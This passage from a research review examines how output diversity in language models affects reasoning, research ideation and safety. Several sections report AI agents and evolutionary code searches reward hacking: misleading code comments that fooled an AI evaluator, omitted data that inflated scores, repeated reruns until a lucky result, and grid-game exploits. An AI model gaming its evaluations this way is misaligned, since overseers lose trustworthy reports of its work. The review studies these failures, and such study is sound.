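From the top row to the middle row, the model stops making errors and keeps all its correct answers, yet total entropy falls by almost half. The model in the bottom row has lost three of its four correct answers but still has more total entropy than the one in the middle row, which is always right.

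Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters using six versions of RLVR. Entropy did not predict which version would be most accurate. One version, GTPO, drove entropy close to zero early in training, yet accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 48.6% to 61.0% for the smaller model and from 36.0% to 71.0% for the larger. In all 12 trained models, wrong answers had higher entropy per token than right answers to the same questions, and the difference was statistically clear in 10.

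Yu and colleagues also grouped valid solutions by mathematical strategy. Every trained model with a reported result had fewer effective strategies than its starting model, keeping between 83.7% and 99.9% of them. Models that kept more strategies tended to have higher pass@64. GTPO kept the fewest at both sizes and had the lowest pass@64. This link is based on 11 models, each trained once, and they call it exploratory.

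Longer training may do more damage. Huang and colleagues found that accuracy eventually dropped sharply under five RLVR recipes, two of which included a divergence penalty. They attribute the drop to the model concentrating on a single strategy. Their remedy uses another language model to suggest several solution methods for each problem, then balances how fast the trained model learns each one. It raised accuracy by up to 13.4 points over the baselines. But accuracy can also collapse for other reasons. In one of Yu and colleagues' runs with a 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 60.8% to 0.2% as answers hit the length limit and stopped giving a final result in the required format.

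### Measuring entropy over correct answers

Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Diversity*, propose counting only correct answers. (They are not the group that trained models for Overton pluralism.) Their effective entropy is

−Σ r(y) · π(y) · log π(y)

where r(y) is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The last column of the entropy table uses this formula, and it ranks the three models sensibly. The measure isn't purely about variety, because it also rises when the model is right more often, as the top two rows show.

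The VEPO method adds effective entropy to the GRPO objective. This gives correct answers extra reinforcement, with more for those the model considers less likely. The evaluation compared VEPO with GRPO and with an ordinary entropy bonus on six mathematics benchmarks, sampling 32 answers per problem.

| Training | 1.5B: accuracy | 1.5B: pass@32 | 7B: accuracy | 7B: pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 48.4 | 70.1 | 58.9 | 77.2 |
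| Ordinary entropy bonus | 48.7 | 69.5 | 59.2 | 76.9 |
| VEPO | 50.6 | 71.6 | 61.1 | 78.5 |

The ordinary bonus slightly lowered pass@32, while VEPO improved both measures. VEPO's gains in accuracy over GRPO were consistent across three pairs of training runs at each model size. To check that the answers were more varied, Fu and colleagues took eight correct answers per problem from each 7-billion-parameter model and grouped them by strategy. VEPO's answers used an average of 2.68 strategies, compared with 2.31 for GRPO's. These comparisons show that VEPO narrows the model less than GRPO does, but they don't include the starting models, so they can't show whether VEPO extends what a model can solve.

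*Guided-RLVR* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead changes how the model samples during training. When the model is uncertain at the end of a sentence, a small controller makes it more likely to continue with a word such as "However" or "If", which can change the direction of its reasoning. This produced the best or equal-best pass@128 on three competition benchmarks, for two models and two training methods. On a separate set of mathematics problems, two other exploration bonuses left the model's answers less varied than ordinary GRPO did. The controller had an advantage, however, because it had learned from another model's reasoning before training began.

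### Evolution strategies

Evolution strategies explore by changing the model's weights. Each step adds random noise to the weights of several copies of the model, scores each copy's answers and moves the original weights toward the noise that scored well. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that the copies together solve a wider range of problems because they succeed on different ones. If one copy solves a problem with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, and each tries once, there is a 91% chance that at least one succeeds. With two attempts from a model that has the average probability, 0.5, the chance is 75%.

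The set of copies has that advantage, but the method returns a single model. Ba and colleagues prove that this model can have the same advantage only under certain conditions, so the experiments matter more. They used the same amount of computation for evolution strategies and GRPO. The first three models in the table were trained on grade-school mathematics and tested on six varied tests. The last was trained on harder problems and tested on four mathematics tests. The table shows average pass@1 and pass@32.

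| Starting model | Before training | GRPO | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 41.0 / 80.2 | 42.9 / 79.9 | 41.5 / 80.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 44.1 / 78.6 | 47.1 / 77.0 | 45.9 / 80.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 60.1 / 83.0 | 61.0 / 81.5 | 59.6 / 83.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 47.7 / 77.4 | 52.9 / 78.0 | 49.9 / 78.9 |

GRPO always scored higher than evolution strategies with one attempt and lower with 32. For the first three models, GRPO fell below the starting model at both 16 and 32 attempts in 15 of 18 comparisons. Evolution strategies avoided most of that loss, but the models also learned less, and the 7-billion-parameter model's pass@1 fell slightly.

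Some of these tests also reward guessing. On GPQA, a set of science questions with four options each, the smallest model scored 21.4% with one attempt, below the 25% expected from chance, and 94.4% with 32 attempts. Varied guesses alone could produce the 94.4% score.

Splitting the same budget between evolution strategies and then GRPO solved 52.3% of the harder problems in one attempt and 79.2% within 32 attempts, close to the better method's score on each measure. With Llama, the same sequence lowered pass@32 to 76.5%, which was worse than GRPO alone.

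### From mathematics to preference training

RLHF has the same sampling problem, since it also learns from answers the model generates. The problem affects DPO less because its training pairs can include answers from people or other models. ReDiPO uses this flexibility to bring back answers from the base model.

Narrowing in RLVR and in preference training has only partly the same causes. Much of the narrowing in RLVR comes from sampling, while in preference training a reward model can add to it by giving good answers unequal scores. Replay could slow the narrowing caused by unequal scores, but it would work against the reward. Many RLVR experiments, including those of Chen and colleagues and Yang and colleagues, also omit the KL penalty that is standard in preference training.

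The remedies also require a way to check answers. Gating depends on whether the model has solved a problem, and effective entropy depends on which answers are correct. A developer could instead set a threshold on a reward model's score, but the method would then encourage varied answers that exploit the reward model's mistakes. Fu and colleagues leave open-ended rewards to future work. Pass@k is also less useful for essays, because someone has to read all k answers to find the good one.

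Preference tuning might also leave less for later reinforcement learning to explore. Olmo 3's Instruct model, for example, had lost most of its base model's diversity before RLVR began. If a rare approach had disappeared by then, RLVR would be unlikely to sample it.

However, a tuned model may also succeed more often, which gives RLVR more to learn from. If tuning raises the success rate on a hard problem from 1% to 5%, for example, the chance of at least one success in a group of eight attempts rises from 8% to 34%. A varied starting point is not enough if most of the varied outputs are wrong. Olmo 3's RL-Zero models stayed varied but did much worse than Instruct on grade-school mathematics.

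None of these experiments isolates the effect of preference tuning. Cai and colleagues' curriculum raised average pass@256 across starting models that included Qwen2.5-7B and its instruction-tuned version, so tuning doesn't seem to rule out later gains. But the instruction-tuned model reflects every stage of its training, not only preference tuning. A direct test would apply the same RLVR to one model's SFT and DPO checkpoints, then compare which problems each resulting model could solve in several hundred attempts.

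## Does diversity lead to better scientific ideas?

A program can check a mathematical answer in seconds, but testing a research idea can take months, so varied ideas are less useful if nobody can tell which ones are worth testing. The debate involves three claims that could each be true without the others: that models repeat their research ideas, that people who use models converge on similar work, and that searching through more varied candidates leads to better discoveries.

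### Models repeat their research ideas

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 4,000 ideas on each of seven topics in language-model research, such as reducing bias. The prompt included the titles of earlier ideas and an instruction not to repeat them. The researchers counted an idea as a duplicate if its embedding similarity to any earlier idea exceeded 0.8. About 200 of the 4,000 ideas (5%) were not duplicates, and new ideas became rarer as the list grew.

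This test gets harder as the list grows, because each idea must differ from every earlier one. People writing 4,000 proposals on one topic would also repeat one another, and Si and colleagues had no human set of that size to compare against. They tested only a released assistant, so we can't tell from the 5% how much of the repetition comes from fine-tuning.

The best of these ideas still seemed original. An AI ranker chose the top ideas, and 79 researchers rated them alongside ideas by 49 human experts, without knowing which ones were AI-generated. On a scale from 1 to 10, the AI ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. The experts may not have offered their best work, since 37 of the 49 came up with their idea on the spot.

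In a follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned 43 researchers to carry out 24 of the AI ideas and 19 of the human ones. These researchers spent an average of 103 hours on each project and wrote a short paper about it, which other experts reviewed without knowing the idea's source.

| Score out of 10 | Human ideas: before | Human ideas: after | AI ideas: before | AI ideas: after |
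|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. The human ideas had higher final scores, but with only 43 projects the differences were not statistically significant. Scores before and after the work were mostly weakly correlated, so even experts struggled to tell from a proposal how well the research would turn out.

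In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) looked for repetition in the type of idea. (They are not the Chen and colleagues cited in earlier sections.) For each of 11,683 published papers, they identified four to eight earlier papers that had probably inspired it. They gave nine models the titles and abstracts of those earlier papers and asked for a new idea. GPT-5.4-mini, one of the nine models, then sorted the human and AI ideas into seven kinds of motivation and seven kinds of method.

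The need to connect separate lines of work motivated 12% of the published papers but 47% to 64% of ideas, depending on the model. Out of seven kinds of motivation, the effective number was about 6.1 for the published papers and between 2.9 and 4.4 for the models. Reasoning before answering narrowed the range further in both models tested. For Qwen3-8B, it raised the share of ideas motivated by connecting separate work from 50% to 71%.

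Part of this difference may come from the task, since the prompt asked for research gaps across the supplied papers, which encourages a model to connect them. However, other prompts gave similar results. The published papers also came from many research teams and had passed peer review, while each model was a single source making one attempt. Ideas that fall into a narrow range of types can still be specific. Claude Sonnet 4.6's ideas scored slightly higher than the published ones for identifying a precise mechanism or limiting factor.

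### People who use models converge

If many people take ideas from the same model, they may end up pursuing the same ones. Suppose ten people each take one idea from the base model in the running example, which gives A, B, C and D with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. On average, they will pursue 3.5 different ideas. If fine-tuning changes the probabilities to 0.64, 0.27, 0.08 and 0.01, the average falls to 2.6, though nobody would notice the drop from their own answer alone.

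Doshi and Hauser reported a similar conflict between individual and collective benefits in 2024. They had about 300 people write very short stories, some without help and others with story ideas from GPT-4. When writers could request up to five ideas, readers rated their stories about 8% more novel than the unaided ones. But the aided stories were roughly 10% more similar to one another.

Switching to another company's assistant may not help much. Wenger and Kenett found in 2025 that different models gave much more similar answers to standard creativity tests than different people did.

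Two reviews of the wider research differ on how much working with AI reduces the diversity of ideas. Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Generative AI and Creativity*, found that people working with AI performed better on creative tasks than people working alone, by 0.27 standard deviations, but that their ideas were less diverse by 0.86 standard deviations, a large effect. De Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 61 effect sizes from 19 studies and found a small but statistically significant loss of diversity. According to PsyPost's *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, the loss also appeared in studies outside the laboratory. The reviews may differ because they included different studies and measures of diversity.

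This evidence is about creative work in general, so the effect on scientists could be larger or smaller. It also doesn't isolate preference training as a cause. De Rooij and Biskjaer compare the effect to fixation, in which seeing examples limits what people think of next. A popular textbook could have a similar influence, though a model can give the same suggestion to far more people at once.

### Searches that keep varied programs

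Automated mathematics offers the best-known evidence that varied candidates help discovery. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, built FunSearch, which looks for a short program that constructs a good solution to a problem. A person supplies a simple starting program and a function that scores solutions. FunSearch keeps its programs in several separate groups, called islands, and repeats these steps:

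1. Choose an island and draw two programs from it, favouring short programs with high scores.
2. Show both to a language model, lower score first, and ask for the next version.
3. Run the new program and score its solution.
4. Store the program if it works.

The islands preserve variety because a strong program on one can't immediately displace different approaches on the others. FunSearch periodically clears the worst-performing half of the islands and restarts each with a copy of a top program from a surviving island.

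One of FunSearch's tasks was the cap set problem, which asks for the largest set of points with no three in a line, in a space where each coordinate can take only three values. In eight dimensions, it found a set of 512 points, more than anyone had found before. The experiments used about a million samples from Codey, a Google model fine-tuned on code. Romera-Paredes and colleagues don't describe any preference training, so this isn't clear evidence about preference-tuned assistants.

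FunSearch's successor, *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), provides that evidence. It used Gemini 2.0 Flash and Pro, both released assistants, to propose changes to whole code files. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), its archive uses methods such as islands or MAP-Elites to balance variety against score. On more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction about 75% of the time and beat it about 20% of the time. It also found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, the first improvement in 56 years. Fine-tuned models produced more new mathematics in 2026, so the narrowing of output from fine-tuning doesn't prevent discovery.

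AlphaEvolve needed only thousands of samples, while FunSearch used millions. AlphaEvolve's results also improved with stronger models, whereas FunSearch did not benefit from larger ones. The two systems differ in many other ways, but the comparison suggests that better proposals can make up for having far fewer samples.

### What the archive adds

Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve without evolution by giving the model the same starting program every time. The results got worse on the two problems they tried, including matrix multiplication. But this version had no varied archive and also couldn't build on its own successes. A search that always started from its best program so far would be a better test of what variety adds.

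*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) compared purpose-built code evolution systems with two much simpler methods on the same budget. One sampled programs from the model independently and kept the best. The other sampled a batch, showed the model some of the programs that ran successfully, and sampled another batch. In every setting, at least one of the two matched or beat the purpose-built system. Taking the better of two baselines favours them slightly, but the result still suggests that elaborate archives often add little. Changing how the problem was set up, and so which programs the search could reach, improved the results more.

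One reason may be that an archive doesn't stop a model from repeating earlier attempts. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded 121 runs of four open systems on mathematical and programming tasks, with 100 rounds per run. About 30% of the lines of code added during a search were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the same search. Most of the models' edits tuned numerical settings, although structural changes were more likely to raise the score. The final program was typically only four to six steps from the starting one, and most of the budget went to branches that didn't lead to it.

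High scores can also result from overfitting. Pelleriti and colleagues re-scored some of the programming solutions on hidden tests and found that two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of the problems they were scored on. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve's public score rose while its hidden-test rating fell by 1,610 points.

Other results are more favourable to variety. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open system that also uses islands. With matched settings and budgets, the system beat two other open systems, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, on six of nine problems. However, its islands are not the only difference, and both of those systems have their own ways of keeping variety. MARA's drug-discovery test is more direct because it changed only the rewards. Its main results showed a modest gain in unique high-scoring molecules.

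### Too little variety or poor judgement?

AlphaEvolve works despite many bad proposals because a program scores every one. In open-ended research, someone has to choose which ideas to test. Suppose a model offers 200 different ideas, 10 of them good, and a laboratory can test only 10. If it chooses at random, it will find an average of 0.5 good ideas. A more varied model that offers 400 ideas, 20 of them good, would give the same average. If a judge could raise the share of good ideas among those tested from 5% to 20%, the laboratory would find two. If an automatic scorer could test everything, however, the more varied model would yield 20 good ideas instead of 10.

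Judges are currently weak. In the 2024 study by Si and colleagues, the best AI judge was only 53.3% accurate at telling the top quarter of ideas from the bottom quarter (guessing would score 50%). Human reviewers agreed with one another only 56.1% of the time on the same test. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton asked models which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. The best model was right on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for people.

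People have often supplied the judgement that AI systems lack. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would guide it to valid solutions.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested agents without such help, giving GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a training technique. It compared their results with SDPO, a recent human method that neither model had seen. Sol's technique, apparently copied from older methods, achieved 15% of SDPO's gain after an adjustment for its slower training. Fable 5's brought no improvement. Both models also reran nearly identical experiments until they got a better score by chance.

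More varied ideas might have helped these two models, since neither found a useful new method. But newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training also fell short. Fable 5.1 had the right idea when it tried to implement SDPO, but it gave up after several negative experiments, which is a failure of judgement or execution.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, saw the same pattern in another setting. They gave agents the research questions from two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars of computing. The agents proposed directions that impressed the papers' authors, but quickly dropped those directions because of poor or synthetic data. Both runs ended with more than half of the budget for model calls unspent, and the authors rejected both of the agents' papers. The researchers disagree about whether the agents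 lacked creativity or became locked into early conclusions, and the study can't settle this because it covered only two papers and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions.

Poor judgement can produce narrow work. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) found that agents began with diverse ideas, then spent the rest of the run tuning whatever had worked first. They were also poor at recognising novelty, and Claude Code repeatedly treated a standard way of adjusting the learning rate as a creative breakthrough. Giving such an agent a reason to return to its other ideas would help more than having it generate additional ones.

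AI research can also succeed without novel ideas. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) found that most of 252 solutions by research agents combined established techniques. The rare novel approaches were not concentrated in the best-performing models, and agents that departed from standard techniques were more likely to exploit loopholes in the evaluation than to find a valid new method. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes how TTT-Discover, an AI system, wrote code for a graphics processor that ran more than 15% better than the best human version. The experts who had set the task said that its strategy resembled the best human ones "but executed better".

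## What does more diversity cost in safety?

Safety training makes a model less likely to give harmful answers. A method that spreads probability more evenly across answers can partly reverse this, and even a small increase in harmful answers matters when a model handles millions of requests. This is the main safety argument for leaving assistants' outputs less diverse. Critics reply that developers can add variety only among acceptable answers, and that uniform behaviour has its own safety problems.

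### Rare answers at large scale

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to a certain request with probability 0.0001. The chance of at least one harmful answer in n samples is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ

which is 0.63 for 10,000 samples. If a change to the model doubles the probability to 0.0002, the chance rises to 0.86. Very little flattening is needed for this. If a single token decides whether the model refuses, raising the temperature from 1 to about 1.08 has the same effect. Ordinary testing would probably miss the change, since a test of 100 samples would find nothing 99% of the time before it and 98% of the time after it.

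Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, looked for such rare answers in five safety-trained models. For each of 313 plainly worded harmful requests, they compared one answer, built from the most likely token at each step, with 10,000 answers sampled at temperature 1. The table shows the share of requests that drew at least one harmful answer.

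| Model | One answer | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of the increase may come from errors by the judge model. If it wrongly flagged one safe answer in every 10,000 as harmful, it would flag at least one answer to 63% of requests even if every answer were safe. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that judges make mistakes. They didn't compare more and less varied versions of the same model, so we can't tell from these figures whether diversity training makes harmful answers more common.

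Developers could check this without drawing billions of samples before they release a model. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates how likely each test request is to produce an undesirable answer. The highest of these probabilities grow predictably as the number of requests increases, so developers can forecast them for up to 1,000 times as many requests as they tested.

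### Predictable behaviour is easier to test

If a model with low output diversity is going to answer a harmful request, it will usually do so in the first test, and developers can then fix the problem. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured how much this predictability depends on sampling. Four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters each responded to 876 harmful requests five times at each of four temperatures, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

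On average, the label varied between runs for 7.8% of requests at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. For Llama-3.1-8B, a single run matched the majority of five runs 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. Three runs at temperature 1 matched it only 94.8% of the time, so a more varied model needs more test runs for equally reliable results.

The less predictable answers were not more harmful on average. Full compliance was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0% of answers, though Larsen suggests that some of those answers may have been incoherent. The instability was concentrated in cases where the right response is unclear. With Llama, 89% of the 112 copyright-related requests were unstable, compared with none of the 15 requests about self-harm.

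Agreement with the majority is a limited measure of safety, however, because it can miss the harmful answers, which matter most. If a model refuses a request four times and gives a harmful answer once, the request still counts as a refusal.

### Adding variety without adding harm

Raising the temperature makes every unlikely answer more likely, whether it is good or bad. Suppose a harmful request has four safe replies with probabilities in the ratio 4:3:2:1, and a harmful reply with probability 0.0001. Applying temperature 2 to whole replies would raise the harmful one to about 0.005, or 50 times its original probability. Making the four safe replies equally likely would leave the harmful one at 0.0001 and give slightly more variety, with 4.0 effective answers compared with 3.8 at temperature 2.

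MARA's even split among high-scoring answers works in this second way only if the reward model scores every harmful reply below the threshold. Developers could also add variety only where people want it, such as in stories and brainstorming. They would still have to check that refusals hadn't changed, because the same weights produce both stories and refusals.

The results so far suggest that a model's outputs can become more diverse without becoming less safe, but that this isn't guaranteed. ReDiPO raised diversity with no measurable loss of safety on HarmBench, though that test could easily have missed an increase in rare harmful answers. Verbalized Sampling left refusal rates almost unchanged, while DDPO, trained on stories from Reddit, had a much higher attack success rate than the original assistant.

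### Refusal as a narrow behaviour

Uniform refusals may be easy to lose. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026; not the Zhang and colleagues cited in earlier sections) argued that models learn stock refusals as a special case with little connection to the rest of what they know. They gave two assistants 1,000 ordinary and 1,000 harmful instructions and compared the first five words of the answers. The most common opening began about 1% of answers to ordinary instructions but over 20% of answers to harmful ones. Half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to harmful instructions began with "I cannot provide information".

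They then fine-tuned models to respond to harmful requests with a fixed refusal, a fixed but unrelated sentence, or a safe answer specific to the request. The models learned both fixed responses almost perfectly within about 100 steps and also used them to answer new harmful requests. Models therefore seem to learn a fixed refusal much as they learn any other fixed string.

Zhang and colleagues trained three models for safety, then fine-tuned them on harmless data to see which safe answers would last. The table shows the share of harmful test requests that got a harmful answer after each stage.

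| Safety dataset | Hard refusals: safety training | Hard refusals: further training | Request-specific answers: safety training | Request-specific answers: further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do-Not-Answer | 49.3% | 74.8% | 28.8% | 58.7% |
| SorryBench | 23.9% | 86.5% | 10.5% | 70.1% |
| BeaverTails | 41.9% | 79.8% | 35.1% | 60.6% |

After further training, the models trained on request-specific answers were safer than those trained on hard refusals, by 16 to 19 percentage points. But they had also started out safer, and the further training still removed much of their protection. On Do-Not-Answer, their rate of harmful responses rose by 30 points, compared with 26 for the hard-refusal models. The rise was clearly smaller only on BeaverTails. These results are better evidence that varied safe answers make a model safer initially than that they keep it safe through further training.

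These answers vary from one request to another, which is cross-input diversity. The experiment doesn't show whether varying repeated answers to the same request would help.

### Disagreement as a warning sign

Varied answers can help software detect mistakes. One method samples several answers to a factual question, groups them by meaning and calculates the entropy of the groups. If ten answers split 4-3-2-1 among four meanings, the entropy is 1.85 bits, a sign of uncertainty. If all ten have the same meaning, the entropy is zero, so the method misses a wrong answer that the model gives every time.

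*Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (Li, Dai and Li, 2026) reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct did this for about 12% of its wrong answers on SQuAD, a reading comprehension test. Fine-tuning models on several wordings of each correct answer raised entropy more for wrong answers than for right ones. With the alarm set to wrongly flag 20% of correct answers, the share of wrong answers it missed fell from 30.3% to 22.4% on SQuAD and from 33.7% to 19.0% on NQ-Open, a set of real search queries.

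Across three models and three datasets, SFT on varied wordings produced better detection than ordinary SFT in seven of nine comparisons. Ordinary SFT also improved detection in most cases, so the variety explains only part of the improvement. SFT on varied wordings reduced accuracy on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, by 4 to 9 percentage points, though ordinary SFT reduced it more. A version that used DPO caused no such loss.

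This use of diversity can conflict with its use in creative work. Li and colleagues note that when a question has several valid answers, the method wrongly counts variety as uncertainty. It works best when a model's wrong answers vary and its right answers are consistent, but a user who wants story ideas needs the good answers to vary.

### Studies that measured safety and diversity

*The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) argues that the loss of variety is itself a safety problem because it erases minority perspectives and narrows human experience. This definition of safety is broader than refusing harmful requests. The paper adds that how to make AI safe without making it homogeneous "remains understudied". Few experiments measure both safety and diversity.

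*Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2026) compares four preference methods for further training a LLaMA-7B model that had been through SFT: DPO, ORPO, PPO (the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF) and KTO, which learns from answers labelled individually as good or bad. It also tests best-of-16 sampling from the SFT model. The table gives attack success rates at temperature 1. The preference data came from the first dataset, and the other two were new to the models.

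| Method | PKU-SafeRLHF | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 19.5% | 58.1% | 91.3% |
| Best-of-16 | 8.0% | 45.3% | 73.9% |
| ORPO | 8.5% | 41.6% | 45.8% |
| KTO | 4.0% | 28.6% | 34.3% |
| PPO | 5.2% | 17.9% | 2.0% |
| DPO | 1.5% | 11.0% | 2.4% |

ORPO was the only preference method that did not reduce embedding diversity below the SFT model's, and it was also the least safe of the four. This doesn't establish a direct trade-off, because ORPO's loss includes the SFT loss, which could keep both diversity and safety close to the starting model's. The SFT model was also unsafe, but its training data contained no safety examples, so its poor safety isn't evidence against diversity. The preference-trained models wrongly refused at most 5.2% of harmless requests, so the safer ones did not achieve their scores by refusing everything.

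More varied sampling did little harm in these tests. Raising the temperature from 0.1 to 1 changed each trained model's attack success rate by less than 5 percentage points, sometimes up and sometimes down. Best-of-16 became safer. Its attack success rate on DataAdvisor fell from 88.1% to 73.9%, probably because the reward model had more varied answers to choose from. These averages are too coarse to show whether very rare answers became more or less likely.

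In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), from the group behind the Olmo 3 comparison, trained base models on safety data about cybercrime and tested them on requests about violence and physical harm. After SFT on the cybercrime data alone, only about 40% of the answers were safe. They then had a larger model write preferred answers to requests from the new domain (pseudo-labelling). With this training data, Llama-3.1-8B gave safe answers more than 95% of the time under every method except PPO.

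Pseudo-labelling reduced diversity in a separate summarisation task. The average embedding distance between summaries of the same text was 0.46 after ordinary SFT, but 0.07 to 0.08 when pseudo-labels were used with methods that learn from a fixed dataset, such as DPO. GRPO, which learns from the model's own samples, gave a distance of 0.25 with pseudo-labels, about the same as DPO without pseudo-labels. GRPO with pseudo-labels scored 95.6% on the safety task.

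Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity only on summaries and safety only on harmful requests, so we can't conclude that one model was both 95.6% safe and fairly diverse. The narrower range of the pseudo-labelled model's summaries also seems to come from the larger model's style. About 10% of its summaries followed a template that began "The article discusses", close to the larger model's rate, compared with 0.2% of human summaries.

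Narrower training did not always preserve safety. Olmo 3 gave safe answers to 95.6% of requests about violence after SFT on pseudo-labels, but adding DPO on the same kind of data cut this to 63.1%.

### Does wider exploration exploit the reward more?

A search for varied solutions can also find ones that exploit flaws in its scoring. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes similar exploits under different optimisation methods, and notes that more kinds of exploits become possible when a search can write whole programs. In one system, a model wrote misleading comments in its code, and an AI evaluator judged the comments instead of the code.

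*Let the Barbarians In* (2025) reports that in evolutionary searches for better computer-systems code, reward hacking was more frequent and harder to spot when the model could rewrite whole files than when it could make only limited edits. One program that was supposed to find cheaper ways to send data to several places cut costs by 90% by leaving out some of the data. The paper compares limits on edits to a KL penalty, since both keep new versions close to their starting point, and recommends full rewrites only when a search needs more structural variety.

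Once a search finds an exploit, selection can spread it. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a single program with an inflated score can become the parent of most later ones. Its system uses a separate agent to inspect each program and bars suspected hacks from becoming parents. A grid like the one in MAP-Elites might slow the spread, because each program competes only with others in its cell, but the grid would also keep the hack as the best entry in its cell.

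*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* reports that reward hacks remained common in AlphaEvolve experiments even after an AI critic had checked the setup for known loopholes. In one case, AlphaEvolve created a new kind of list and redefined its length. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes unintentional reward hacking in safety research, when researchers used AlphaEvolve to design probes, which are classifiers that read a model's internal activations.

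Too little exploration can also cause reward hacking. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, trained Qwen2.5 models on simple grid games that have a visible reward and a hidden score for what the designers wanted. In one game, the agent is supposed to complete laps of a track, but it can earn reward by stepping back and forth over a single tile. Models with 7 and 14 billion parameters earned a visible reward of about 22 and a hidden score near 0, compared with about 50 for completing laps. The models found the exploit immediately and never tried a full lap.

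Encouraging exploration did not solve the problem. In another game, prompts that told the model to consider unexplored areas only delayed the exploit. A small entropy bonus did not affect the exploits, and one ten times as large made the output incoherent. Çağatan and Zhao conclude that random variation between tokens is a poor substitute for committing to a different plan.

The effect of wider exploration probably depends on whether the exploit or the intended solution is easier to find. A narrow model will settle on an obvious exploit and needs more exploration to find anything better, but a wider search is more likely to discover an obscure exploit. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 doesn't test this directly. Allowing full rewrites changes both how varied a search's programs are and what the search can tamper with, and Çağatan and Zhao's models didn't explore for long enough to show whether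 exploration would help.

### Storing harmful test material

A red-teaming archive contains many different attacks that work, which makes it both useful to developers and dangerous. Quality-diversity search increases the danger because it tries to cover as many categories of harm as possible and keeps the strongest attack in each. The archive remains dangerous after developers patch the original target, because attacks often work on other models too. Archives of models need similar care, since about a third of EvoPref's stored adapters favoured helpfulness over safety.

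Developers need this material for safety training on red-team findings and for later tests, so they can't just delete it. They can restrict access, record who uses it, and publish success rates and coverage without the attacks themselves. However, secrecy makes the results harder to check. Classifiers' results can differ widely on which attacks succeeded, as they did in one test of Rainbow Teaming, and outsiders can't resolve the differences without seeing the prompts and answers. Giving vetted researchers controlled access would allow such checks without making the attacks public.
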